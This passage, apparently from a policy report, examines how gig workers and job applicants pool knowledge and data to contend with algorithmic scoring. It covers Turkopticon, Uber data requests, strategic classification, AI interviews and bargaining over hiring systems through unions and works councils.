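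Drivers had to guess most of these rules, but a European Union directive requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions and how a worker's behaviour affects them. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. Better information could help a campaign choose its threshold, but it could also make workers decline less often. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan, each represented by a language model told to maximise its own net income. The platform offered to pay idle drivers to move to busier areas. The simulated drivers declined about 80% of these offers without an explanation of the rules and about 25% with one.

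## Freelancers and crowd workers who pool what they know

DoorDash drivers could see roughly what an order paid before refusing it, but Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, hides the formula for a score that affects how easily clients find freelancers. Freelancers can see each other's scores on public profiles, but not what raised or lowered them, so the obvious remedy is to share their experiences. Doing so can help workers decide which jobs to take and which employers to avoid, though it doesn't change what the platform's software has learned.

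### A score with a hidden formula

*Expanding the Locus of Resistance* describes how Uber, TaskRabbit and Upwork all feed customers' ratings into the algorithms that manage their workers. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied how freelancers cope when they can't tell what else goes into the score. He spent over three years on a large platform he calls TalentFinder, which works much like Upwork. *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* says he interviewed freelancers and the people hiring them, and read the company's messages and discussion forums.

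The platform had introduced the hidden formula to separate freelancers' scores more clearly. Freelancers wanted to do what the formula rewarded but couldn't work out what that was. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Rahman calls their situation an "invisible cage" because they couldn't predict what the criteria would be or when they would change.

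In a 2019 study of Upwork, Jarrahi and Sutherland describe freelancers discussing the algorithm on forums, running small experiments, asking clients for particular ratings and moving work off the platform. A freelancer does most of these things alone. If she persuades a client to give her five stars, she moves up by displacing somebody else. If she takes a client off the platform, she escapes the score for that job but probably loses the good review that would have raised it.

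Workers pool knowledge only in the forum discussions, and even there they may disagree about what a platform's scores mean. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, found that freelancers on a major platform saw its scores in different ways, for example as a barrier, a way to get noticed, or simply the rules of the game. These views helped to explain how they responded.

Freelancers would learn more from a planned experiment than from scattered anecdotes. A freelancer whose score falls after she closes a contract without getting feedback can't tell whether the missing feedback or an earlier client's complaint caused the fall. If 40 freelancers recorded every contract and every change in their scores, they could check whether scores usually fell after contracts without feedback. They would have to finish before the platform changed the formula again, and they might not notice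 if it did.

### Workers who rate the employer

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks such as labelling data, workers had more trouble with the people who supplied the ratings than with the formula. Employers there, called requesters, can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of her tasks that requesters have accepted, and a low rating shuts her out of many jobs.

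Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon in 2009 so that workers could screen employers. In *Turkopticon*, they describe it as a system that lets workers publicise and evaluate their dealings with employers. Workers review these employers, called requesters, on matters such as pay and communication, and a browser extension shows the reviews to other workers while they choose tasks. In *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, Silberman and Irani (2016) report 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, about seven each on average, and 35,000 users of the extension.

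A worker who reads a warning can avoid a requester who doesn't pay. But the warning doesn't help her approval rating if she has already done the work, and Amazon didn't change its rules in response to the reviews. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), a retrospective on the project, concludes that Amazon had in effect outsourced the care of its workers to volunteers without asking them. Amazon knew about the site. A member of the Turkopticon team told the German union IG Metall that the company had bought the domain name turkopticon.com in 2009.

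Reviews can also be false. According to the same interview, workers sometimes abused the system. An academic researcher once added invented reviews as an experiment, and Turkopticon's users spent several days tracing them (Salehi, Irani and colleagues, 2015, *We Are Dynamo*). Workers' data on employers is therefore open to the same kind of tampering that a collective might try on an employer's data.

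In 2019 Irani began handing the project over to workers, who used it to campaign as well as share reviews. In a 2020 survey, the overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that Amazon should stop "mass rejections", in which a requester rejects a large batch of work at once. Sherry Stanley, the first worker to become lead organiser, had once received more than 80 rejections from a single requester.

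This is worse for newcomers. If a worker with 1,000 accepted tasks and no rejections gets 80 rejections, her rating falls to 92.6%. To get back to 99%, she needs 6,920 more accepted tasks and no further rejections. A worker with 100,000 accepted tasks would still have a rating of 99.9%. The campaigners' petition proposed that when a requester rejects everything, only a limited number of rejections, such as ten a day, should count towards a worker's rating. With a limit of ten, the newcomer's rating would have fallen only to 99%, though the requester could still have refused to pay her.

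The petition drew a few thousand signatures. Amazon's staff corresponded and met with the organisers over three years but took no concrete action. In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its tasks, which paid a penny each. Six months later Amazon admitted that the rejections were wrong, but refused to compensate the workers for their lost pay or the damage to their reputations. The unpaid wages came to about $700, so the damaged ratings probably cost the workers far more.

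Organisers did get some help for individual workers. They set up a way to restore accounts that Amazon had suspended by mistake, and they sent Amazon staff a weekly report on badly behaved requesters. In 2024 they widened the project to all data workers, partly because much of the work had moved to other platforms. Irani co-founded the project, so she is not a neutral source, but her account is frank about its failure to change Amazon's policy.

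### Campaigns that stall or turn into arguments

The same difficulty in turning complaints into action had already led Salehi and colleagues to build Dynamo, a website where Mechanical Turk workers could propose and organise campaigns. They spent more than a year talking to workers and found that many feared losing their accounts if Amazon saw them as agitators.

Dynamo's sign-up process had to prove that somebody was a real worker without revealing which one. Workers received a one-time registration code after completing a Mechanical Turk task open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks. The site kept no record linking the code to the worker's account. Members then picked a randomly generated name, such as "light_dragonfly", which also hid their identity from people they had quarrelled with on other forums.

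Anyone could propose an idea in 140 characters, and an idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more for than against. In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. One, prompted by the invented Turkopticon reviews, produced guidelines for academics who use Mechanical Turk, which 171 workers and 45 researchers signed. The other was a call for workers to write to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about who they were. The press covered it, and 21 people posted their letters on the site.

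Both campaigns nearly failed. Salehi and colleagues call one danger stalling, when people see no progress and stop contributing. The guidelines sat half-finished for weeks until one worker spent 20 hours finishing the draft. The other danger is friction, when disagreement puts people off. One member criticised the guidelines for conflicting with Amazon's terms of service. Another feared that the letters might attract lawmakers whose rules would threaten the whole platform. Trying to fix one problem could cause the other, since a quick decision that keeps a campaign moving may anger those who disagree with it.

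The researchers kept the campaigns going by setting deadlines for debates, making provisional changes that anyone could ask them to undo, pointing to achievable successes such as publication on a well-known academic blog, and restating criticisms as specific proposals. This work could not be automated, and it succeeded only because the workers had come to trust the researchers. Dynamo therefore provides little evidence of what workers could have done without a university team giving them so much time.

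Neither campaign tried to change an algorithm. But some requesters referred to the guidelines in their tasks, which suggests that pooled knowledge can change how individual employers behave even when the platform stays the same.

### Getting the records from Uber

Turkopticon relied on what workers noticed and chose to report. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers in Britain and Europe, instead gets data from the platforms. European and British data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A driver can authorise Worker Info Exchange to request her data and combine it with other drivers'.

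Companies don't always cooperate. Fortune (2020) reported that a drivers' union had complained that Uber was withholding notes and tags, such as "negative attitude", that appeared on drivers' profiles. *FairFare* (2025) describes how platforms' failure to comply hampered Worker Info Exchange, and points out that such data is mostly valuable in aggregate. One driver's trip data may show that she earned less this year, but not whether other drivers did too.

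For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with the organisation to combine the records of 258 British Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each data request typically returned 40 to 45 disorganised files. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. Among other things, they wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept, because the company had stopped showing them what passengers paid and barred them from asking.

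Uber used to keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber's median share then rose to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half, though the mean stayed at 25% and Uber maintained that its share was stable. It tended to take a larger share of more expensive fares, so the money it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% from the period before February 2022.

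Drivers' average inflation-adjusted pay per hour, counting time spent waiting, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This suggests that a campaign of refusing trips might not raise pay, but the difference was small and may have had other causes.

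The drivers had volunteered, and they were a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 in Britain. Binns and colleagues also warn that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Even so, no driver could have discovered the pattern in Uber's share from her own app.

The researchers also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day, and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips.

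Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made much of what drivers had learned useless, at least until they could learn the new patterns. The results are too erratic to confirm this. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, which is hard to explain if the old patterns had disappeared. Uber also changed what one of the fare fields meant in February 2022, so some of the apparent shift in patterns may have come from how the data was recorded.

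Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week, but not for each trip. It is unclear whether the data requests contributed to this change, which gave drivers more information but did not alter how Uber set their pay. Dynamic pricing remained in dispute in September 2026, when Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that the organisation accuses Uber of breaching privacy law and pushing down earnings.

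Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* that the claimants put the average loss for affected British drivers at £5,300 a year since 2021. At the fall of £3.14 an hour found in the pooled records, a driver would lose that much over about 1,700 hours of work a year, although the two figures cover different periods and drivers. The drivers are now using pooled data to challenge Uber's pay system in court.

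Workers can also record data themselves instead of waiting for the company to provide it. The WeClock app lets workers log data such as their hours and travel and share the log with a union. Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative in the United States, pooled drivers' records of their trips and earnings. Such logs can show how much time drivers spend unpaid, but they can't show what a passenger paid unless the ride-hailing app displays it.

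### What is worth keeping secret

Pooling is most useful when knowledge keeps its value after workers share it. For example, everyone who reads a warning about a requester who never pays can avoid that requester, whereas a well-paid task may be gone before most readers of a tip about it can reach it.

Knowledge of a scoring formula can lose its value, as self-praise did in the résumé rankings. If a platform's score rewards the number of completed contracts, a freelancer who finds this out can raise her score by asking a client to split one job into five. If she posts the trick on a forum and everyone uses it, her advantage disappears and clients learn less from the number of contracts. The platform can also read the forum and may change the formula.

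This gives platforms a real reason for secrecy, but mainly about things that workers can easily manipulate. Mechanical Turk workers know how their approval rating works but can't do much to raise it except complete more tasks, because requesters decide what to accept. Telling them how many rejections they had, and why, would help them challenge mistakes and do little to encourage gaming. Uber's share of the fare isn't a measure of drivers' quality, so this reason doesn't apply to keeping it secret.

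Workers face a similar choice about their own plans. Dynamo hid its members' names but not their proposals, and Irani left some details out of her history to avoid disadvantaging organisers. A closed group is safer, but it recruits more slowly and has fewer people to spot a false report. Secrecy makes sense for a tactic that a platform could block if it found out. It matters much less for pooled pay records like the Uber drivers', as long as the drivers' names stay private, because Uber already has the data.

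## How employers can respond: filtering, discounting and replacing the signal

An employer that finds out about a planted dash can easily delete it from every résumé before it next trains its model. If it only suspects a campaign, it doesn't know which mark to look for, but it can filter out everything rare, give less weight to whatever applicants can easily change, or stop relying on written applications and collect something else, such as interviews. Most of the work on filtering and discounting is mathematical, whereas researchers have tested interviews on tens of thousands of real applicants.

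### Filtering out rare marks

A small group can succeed with a planted mark because hardly anyone else has it. Suppose a platform deletes, before training, every feature that appeared in fewer than 1% of résumés from before the campaign. The group then has to choose a mark that at least one person in a hundred already has. In the earlier example, where one ordinary résumé in a thousand had the mark (ξ = 0.001), the bound from Hardt and colleagues put the critical mass for 90% success at about 1%. With one in a hundred (ξ = 0.01), the same worst-case formula gives 0.01/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 9%. On a platform with 100,000 freelancers, the group would have to grow from about 990 members to about 9,090.

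The filter does more harm to workers who can change only their text. If some kinds of résumé have a one-in-ten chance of the target label, the critical mass for those workers rises from 9% to 90%. But a group can also use a common mark that already tends to appear with the target label, such as a course that many web developers list. If the target label trails by only 20 points among people who have the mark, 2% of the platform is enough even after filtering.

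The platform has to build its list from older résumés, because a group with 1% of the current ones would make its own mark common enough to be listed. But a fixed list leaves out every new skill, so a freelancer who has learned a recent programming language gets no credit for it until the platform updates the list.

Many rare résumé features are useful. With 100,000 résumés, a 1% filter deletes any feature found in fewer than 1,000 of them, which would probably include specialist licences, less common languages and the names of most foreign universities. A certificate that 300 people hold could be the best predictor of good work, but the model could not learn from it. The loss would matter little to a call centre but a great deal to a platform that matches specialists with specialist jobs. The filter would also mainly harm people with unusual backgrounds.

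Workers could get round the filter by combining ordinary features. Three unrelated features that each appear in 10% of résumés appear together in only 0.1%. The platform can't delete every rare combination, because almost every résumé contains one.

These numbers come from a worst-case bound, and there is no well-documented case of an employer filtering its data to stop a workers' campaign. Companies do clean data for ordinary reasons, as pymetrics did when it set extreme values to a fixed limit. Solanki and colleagues found that adding noise to protect privacy also raises the critical mass, but it too can make the model less accurate.

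### Giving less weight to what applicants can change

Filtering does not help when a feature is common and informative but easy to inflate, such as the number of skills on a résumé that match the job advertisement. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this problem in *Strategic Classification* as a game between Jury (here the employer) and Contestant (here the applicant). The employer announces a rule for accepting people, and the applicant then alters her record if acceptance is worth more to her than the effort or expense of altering it. The employer wants decisions that are correct for the original record. The paper gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

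An employer that expects applicants to inflate their scores can raise the pass mark. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people who honestly score at least 50 are qualified, and every applicant can inflate her score by up to two points. The best pass mark is then 52, which all qualified applicants, and only they, can reach, so every decision is correct. But someone whose honest score is 50 has to inflate it to get a job she was already qualified for.

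Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a score should get when some people inflate it more than others. An applicant's observed score is

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the score she would get without inflating it, which is what the employer wants to know. β is the weight the employer gives the score, γ is how readily she inflates it, and m is how easy the score is to inflate in general. She inflates the score more when the employer gives it more weight. The employer rates her at βx plus a constant.

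In their example, m is 1, and η and γ vary equally and independently. The employer's average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from inflation. Frankel and Kartik give the weights in the table, and the errors follow from the formula.

| How the employer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
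|---|---|---|
| Trains on old scores and ignores inflation | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, an employer that ignores score inflation does no better than one that ignores the score. Retraining improves the result and brings the weight on the score to 0.68. This weight is performatively stable, because retraining on the scores it produces gives 0.68 again. A weight of 0.59 works even better, but only if the employer can keep it there. Applicants inflate less when the score counts for less, so the new scores are more reliable, and a fresh analysis would recommend a weight of 0.74. If the employer switched to that weight, its error would drop to 0.26 until applicants noticed, then climb to 0.37 as they inflated more.

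Suppose one applicant would score 1 without inflation and doesn't inflate, while another would score 0 but has a γ of 1. At a weight of 1, both show a score of 1 and the employer can't tell them apart. At a weight of 0.59, the second applicant shows a score of only 0.59. Multiplying the scores by the weight gives ratings of 0.59 and 0.35, so the employer ranks the two correctly but rates the honest applicant well below the 1 she deserves.

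The best weight falls as inflation gets easier. If language models tripled m, it would drop from 0.59 to about 0.33.

A small employer may gain nothing from this advice. People send much the same résumé to many employers, so they won't inflate it less because one of them has lowered a weight, and that employer would just lose accuracy. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks that use credit scores, and suggest that a competitive market will end up with the weight that retraining produces (0.68 in the example). A dominant platform could keep a lower weight, and perhaps so could a vendor that serves many employers. The advice can also be wrong if the employer values γ itself. In a sales job, for example, a talent for making an ordinary record sound impressive may be useful.

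Clients on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to tailored cover letters. They did so in response to the letters they received, which is closer to retraining than to committing in advance to discount the signal.

### Who pays for the employer's caution

Stricter rules also burden applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average effort or money that qualified people would need to spend to be accepted. It proves that if an institution becomes more accurate by anticipating manipulation, this burden always rises. The proof assumes that worsening a record takes no effort or money and that larger improvements take more than smaller ones.

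The burden is also uneven. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, with qualified applicants' honest scores spread evenly between 50 and 60. Gaining an extra point takes one hour of work in the first group and two in the second, perhaps because its members can't afford coaching. With a pass mark of 52, the burden averages 0.2 hours per qualified person in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Raising the pass mark to 54 doubles the employer's safety margin, but the averages rise to 0.8 and 1.6 hours, so the gap between the groups quadruples.

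A group can be at a disadvantage even when improving a record is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more of them, so an employer might reasonably penalise errors. But careful non-native speakers make them too, so they start further below the pass mark and have to improve more to reach it.

Milli and colleagues also looked at 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the cut-off increased the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard it would be for borrowers to raise them. They conclude that institutions should often choose a cut-off between the one that ignores manipulation and the one that is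 most accurate.

How much an employer can demand depends on applicants' alternatives. In theoretical work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, people will spend up to the full value of a service to satisfy a monopolist's model, but less if they have an alternative. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, this power disappears entirely. Job seekers can't count on competition to protect them in this way, because applicants may outnumber vacancies however many employers are hiring.

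### Why these models don't fit a group

Strategic classification assumes that the employer learns its rule from unaltered, correctly labelled records, and that manipulation begins only after the rule is announced. But a group that plants a mark, such as a dash, alters the records from which the employer learns the rule. Raising the pass threshold by two points won't help if the model has learned to add ten points for a dash. The employer could discount the dash to its correct weight of zero, but only if it knew about the dash. In their 2023 paper on collective action, Hardt and colleagues call their approach a "conceptual reversal" of strategic classification, because the workers anticipate what the firm will learn instead of the firm anticipating what they will do.

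Coordination also changes the effort and expense of responding to an algorithm. In the standard models, each applicant works out her own response and bears the full burden of it. In a group, one person can find out what works and a thousand can copy it. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge spreads gradually, Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution might raise its threshold gradually too.

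Two more recent papers relax some of these assumptions. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lets people imitate their peers, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the theory's assumption about how rationally they respond. In both, people still react to a classifier the firm has already chosen, so neither covers a group that changes what the classifier learns.

### Interviews in place of written applications

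If written applications have lost most of their value, an employer can collect evidence that is harder to fake. Interviews used to be too expensive for a first screening of thousands of people, but software can now conduct them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms.

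The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose either. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Everyone who completed the interview took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed both and decided whether to make an offer.

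| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Relative change in offers | – | +12% |
| Relative change in people who started the job | – | +18% |
| Relative change in people still employed after a month | – | +17% |

The percentages cover all applicants in each group, so most of the 17% reflects the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI interviewed were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. Recruiters may have been more lenient with people they hadn't spoken to, since they gave them fewer low scores and more medium ones. But leniency alone should have made the extra hires leave sooner, and they didn't. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive. A month is still a short time, and these were entry-level jobs with very high turnover. After the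 study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company.

*Better Together* (2025) tests whether interviews work better than résumés, which the experiment comparing two kinds of interviewer could not show. In a randomised experiment with 36,862 applicants, the share of candidates who passed the final interview was 20 percentage points higher with AI interviews than with conventional résumé screening, though passing doesn't show that they would do the job well. The paper attributes the increase partly to the AI interview attracting highly motivated people. That would make taking the interview a signal of motivation, as writing a tailored letter used to be, because it takes up an applicant's time.

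Interviews have their own drawbacks. In the Philippine study, 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the calls had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

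Other evidence of how employers are changing is less precise. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers are replacing face-to-face interviews with online ones in which applicants submit answers without talking to anyone, and that they now widely use AI to assess the answers. This may make cheating easier, since nobody is there to ask a follow-up question. An article in the trade publication Reworked, *ai interview agents redefine the job application*, describes agents that interview applicants, score them and pass them to the next stage without a human recruiter, and presents them as a way to handle very large numbers of applications. Neither source shows how many employers have stopped relying on written applications.

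Employers can also use tests, referrals or records that applicants don't write. Recruiters in the Philippine study gave more weight to the language test, and less to the interview score, when the AI had conducted the interview. Supervised tests are hard to fake, but employers have to arrange the supervision. Referrals cost little but favour people who already know an employee. Past ratings can be a poor substitute, as they were on Freelancer.com, and new workers don't have any.

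If every employer switches to the same replacement signal, they will make the same mistakes. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two firms that choose from the same pool, in which half the workers are highly productive and CVs and letters are equally informative. If one firm reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both read the same document, the figure is 69%.

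### What workers could do with the new data

A vendor could later train a model on an interview's recording, transcript and recruiter's score. Recruiters would supply the labels, so a group of applicants that planted an unusual phrase in its answers would not control how those answers were labelled. Job applicants who can change only their text have the same problem.

Pooling information looks more promising. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more consistent than people's. This helps recruiters compare candidates, but it would also make a list of likely questions more useful to the next applicant. Jabarian and Henkel also warn that an AI interviewer has to cope with applicants who repeat buzzwords or read from a script.

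Employers can also learn about applicants from whether they choose an AI or a human interviewer. When given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but puts less experienced ones at a disadvantage. Applicants could remove this signal by all agreeing to choose the same option, but the most skilled would have little reason to join because the signal favours them.

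### When the employer gains by cooperating

Employers often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable. The rules can leak, and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people who don't know the rule will still try to manipulate their records. They will waste some of that effort on things the employer doesn't value.

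Disclosure makes most sense for criteria that people can meet only by becoming better at the job. If an employer announces that it will test applicants on database queries, some will learn to write them, whereas if it announces that it counts how often the word "database" appears in applications, they will add the word. An employer that can't safely disclose a criterion should ask whether it is worth keeping. Milli and colleagues make a similar suggestion about requirements that place a heavy burden on applicants and add little accuracy, such as some university entrance tests.

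PSG Global Solutions is a documented case of partial disclosure. It told applicants that they were talking to an AI and that a human would make the decision, but not what its recruiters were looking for. These applicants accepted offers about as often as those interviewed by a human.

An agreement on rules could help an employer more than any of its defences. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the employer's error is 0.29 even when it gives scores the best weight. If applicants inflated their scores half as readily, the employer could raise the weight to 0.77 and its error would fall to 0.14. If nobody inflated their scores, it could take every score at face value and make no error. Honest applicants would gain too, because the employer would no longer mark down their scores because others inflate theirs.

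The more an employer trusts a score, the more each applicant gains by inflating it, so employers have little reason to rely on a promise from thousands of strangers to describe themselves accurately. A union or professional body could provide more dependable information by checking its members' skills, and in return an employer might agree to explain its criteria or limit how it uses the data. The employer would have less reason to agree if it could replace written applications cheaply, as AI interviews may now allow.

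## Bargaining over the hiring system

When workers alter their data, the employer still chooses which staff to label as good examples, what information to collect and whether anyone reviews the applicants the software rejects. Bargaining can change these decisions directly, including the labels, which most workers can't otherwise change. Its weakness is that people with a right to bargain usually have the job already, while screening software acts on people who don't.

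### What an agreement can settle

A union at one of pymetrics' clients could have negotiated how the client chose the employees used as positive examples, for instance by requiring more than one manager's opinion. It could also have negotiated limits on the data, or a second attempt at the games for applicants within the 330 days during which pymetrics reused their results.

Employers could limit the time human review takes by reading only a random sample of the rejected applications. For an average pymetrics position, about 1,000 applications would have scored below the pass mark. Reading all of them at two minutes each would take over 33 hours, while reading a random sample of 100 would take just over three. If the employer hired a few people from the sample, it would also begin to learn how applicants the algorithm would have rejected perform on the job.

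Platform work provides some evidence that review catches mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and concern lost accounts rather than hiring. A rejected applicant has even less chance of getting a mistake corrected, because usually nobody investigates.

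The other terms depend on disclosure, because a union that doesn't know what data a model uses can't tell whether the employer has kept a promise to exclude certain data.

In 1989, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, ruled that an employer had to bargain before drug-testing current employees (*Johnson-Bateman*), but not before testing applicants, because they were not yet its employees (*Star Tribune*). By the same reasoning, a US employer could probably introduce screening software for applicants without bargaining, though a union would have a stronger case if the software also decided promotions. The question seems to be untested.

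### The union hiring hall

Unions have sometimes gained much more control over hiring than this. Before 1934, longshoremen on the US Pacific coast got work through the "shape-up", in which men gathered near the docks each morning and a foreman picked the ones he wanted. Favouritism and bribes were common. After an 83-day strike, an arbitration board ordered employers and the union to run hiring halls jointly and share the expense. The union chose the dispatcher, who decided which man went to which job.

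The halls came to use a rule called "low man out", which sent the registered man with the fewest hours to work first. If three men had worked 60, 72 and 80 hours and a ship needed two of them, the men with 60 and 72 hours got the job. Anyone could check the result against the list of hours. Foremen's past choices did not shape the rule, so a foreman who disliked union men could no longer pass his preference on to the next day's hiring.

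The employers accepted this after a strike closed their ports. Longshoremen could strike because they already worked there, even though they had to be rehired every few days. Someone applying for her first job at a bank cannot strike, because she has no work to withhold.

In 1947, Congress banned the closed shop, in which employers could hire only union members. Hiring halls survived, but they had to serve non-members too. In 1961, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Teamsters Local 357 v. NLRB* that they were lawful as long as they did not discriminate. The NLRB ruled in 1963 that an employer must bargain over a hiring hall if a union proposes one, so bargaining can cover people the employer has not yet hired.

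A hiring hall changes who controls access to work, but it does not guarantee outsiders fair treatment, because somebody still decides who may register. In 1975, a federal court found that Local 28 of the sheet metal workers' union in New York had discriminated against non-white applicants for its apprenticeships. Its entrance examination and school-diploma requirement disproportionately excluded them and were unrelated to job performance. In 1986, the Supreme Court upheld an order setting a goal of 29% non-white membership. A union that negotiates the criteria for a screening model could favour its members' friends and relatives in much the same way.

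### Germany's works councils

German employees can elect a works council, a body that represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 95 of the Works Constitution Act, guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer, regrading or dismissal "require the approval of the works council" (English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice). In 2021, parliament added paragraph 2a, which extends this requirement to cases where "artificial intelligence is used when drafting the guidelines".

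A works council's power over hiring guidelines depends on the size of the workplace. In workplaces with up to 500 employees, the council can block the employer's guidelines but can't require the employer to write any. If the two sides disagree, the employer can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and whose decision is binding. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand guidelines on technical, personal and social criteria, and either side can take a deadlock to the committee.

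Suppose a firm with 800 employees wants software that ranks applicants. Its works council could ask for guidelines that rule out career gaps as a criterion and require a person to read a sample of the low-ranked applications. If the firm hired someone in breach of those guidelines, the works council could refuse consent within a week under section 99, and the firm would have to ask a labour court to override the refusal. Section 94 also requires the works council's approval for staff questionnaires and general assessment criteria, which gives it some say over the data.

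It is less clear whether a trained model counts as a guideline. Paragraph 2a refers to using AI to draft guidelines, but nobody drafts the weights that a model learns from past hires. The metalworkers' union IG Metall (2023) advises works councils that tools for rating or selecting applicants are in effect selection guidelines and need consent, even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Luther, in *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*, reads the section as covering guidelines that an AI application generates by itself. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the right may apply where AI establishes or applies selection guidelines, but typically not to a general assistant that only summarises information or helps with drafting. An assistant that summarises 300 résumés could still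 influence which ones a recruiter reads, and the courts do not appear to have ruled on that use.

A works council can bring in an outside expert to help it understand the software. According to an article in the National Law Review, the law now always treats such an expert as necessary when an employer introduces AI, and the employer pays. IG Metall recommends using one because errors can come from the firm's own training data as well as from the software. RUB/IGM, a centre run jointly by Ruhr University Bochum and the union, has published a model agreement on AI that firms and works councils can adapt, along with a commentary.

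An employer that defies a court order to reverse a hire faces a fine of up to €250 a day, which a large firm would hardly notice. A court injunction that keeps new software switched off until the two sides agree is a much more serious threat. These rights may change soon. Covington reports that the German government has asked employers and unions for proposals to make AI easier and quicker to introduce while respecting co-determination, the principle that some decisions need the works council's agreement.

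The act also puts the interests of current employees ahead of those of outside applicants. A works council can ask the firm to advertise vacancies internally before filling them, and it can object to a permanent hire if the firm passed over an equally suitable employee on a fixed-term contract. But it can't make the firm hire a rejected applicant.

Even so, Germany's Federal Labour Court has interpreted section 99 as requiring employers to show the works council the documents of everyone who applied, including people they rejected, and in 2023 it accepted digital access as enough. A works council could therefore compare the applications that the software ranked highly with those it ranked poorly. Applicants never see this information, but a group of them would need it to estimate the effect of a planted mark.

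### Spain's right to know, and the Just Eat agreement

Spain gives workers' representatives information but not a veto. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and in May 2021 the government followed with a decree known as the Rider Law. The decree presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also added a paragraph to article 64 of the Workers' Statute that applies to companies in every industry.

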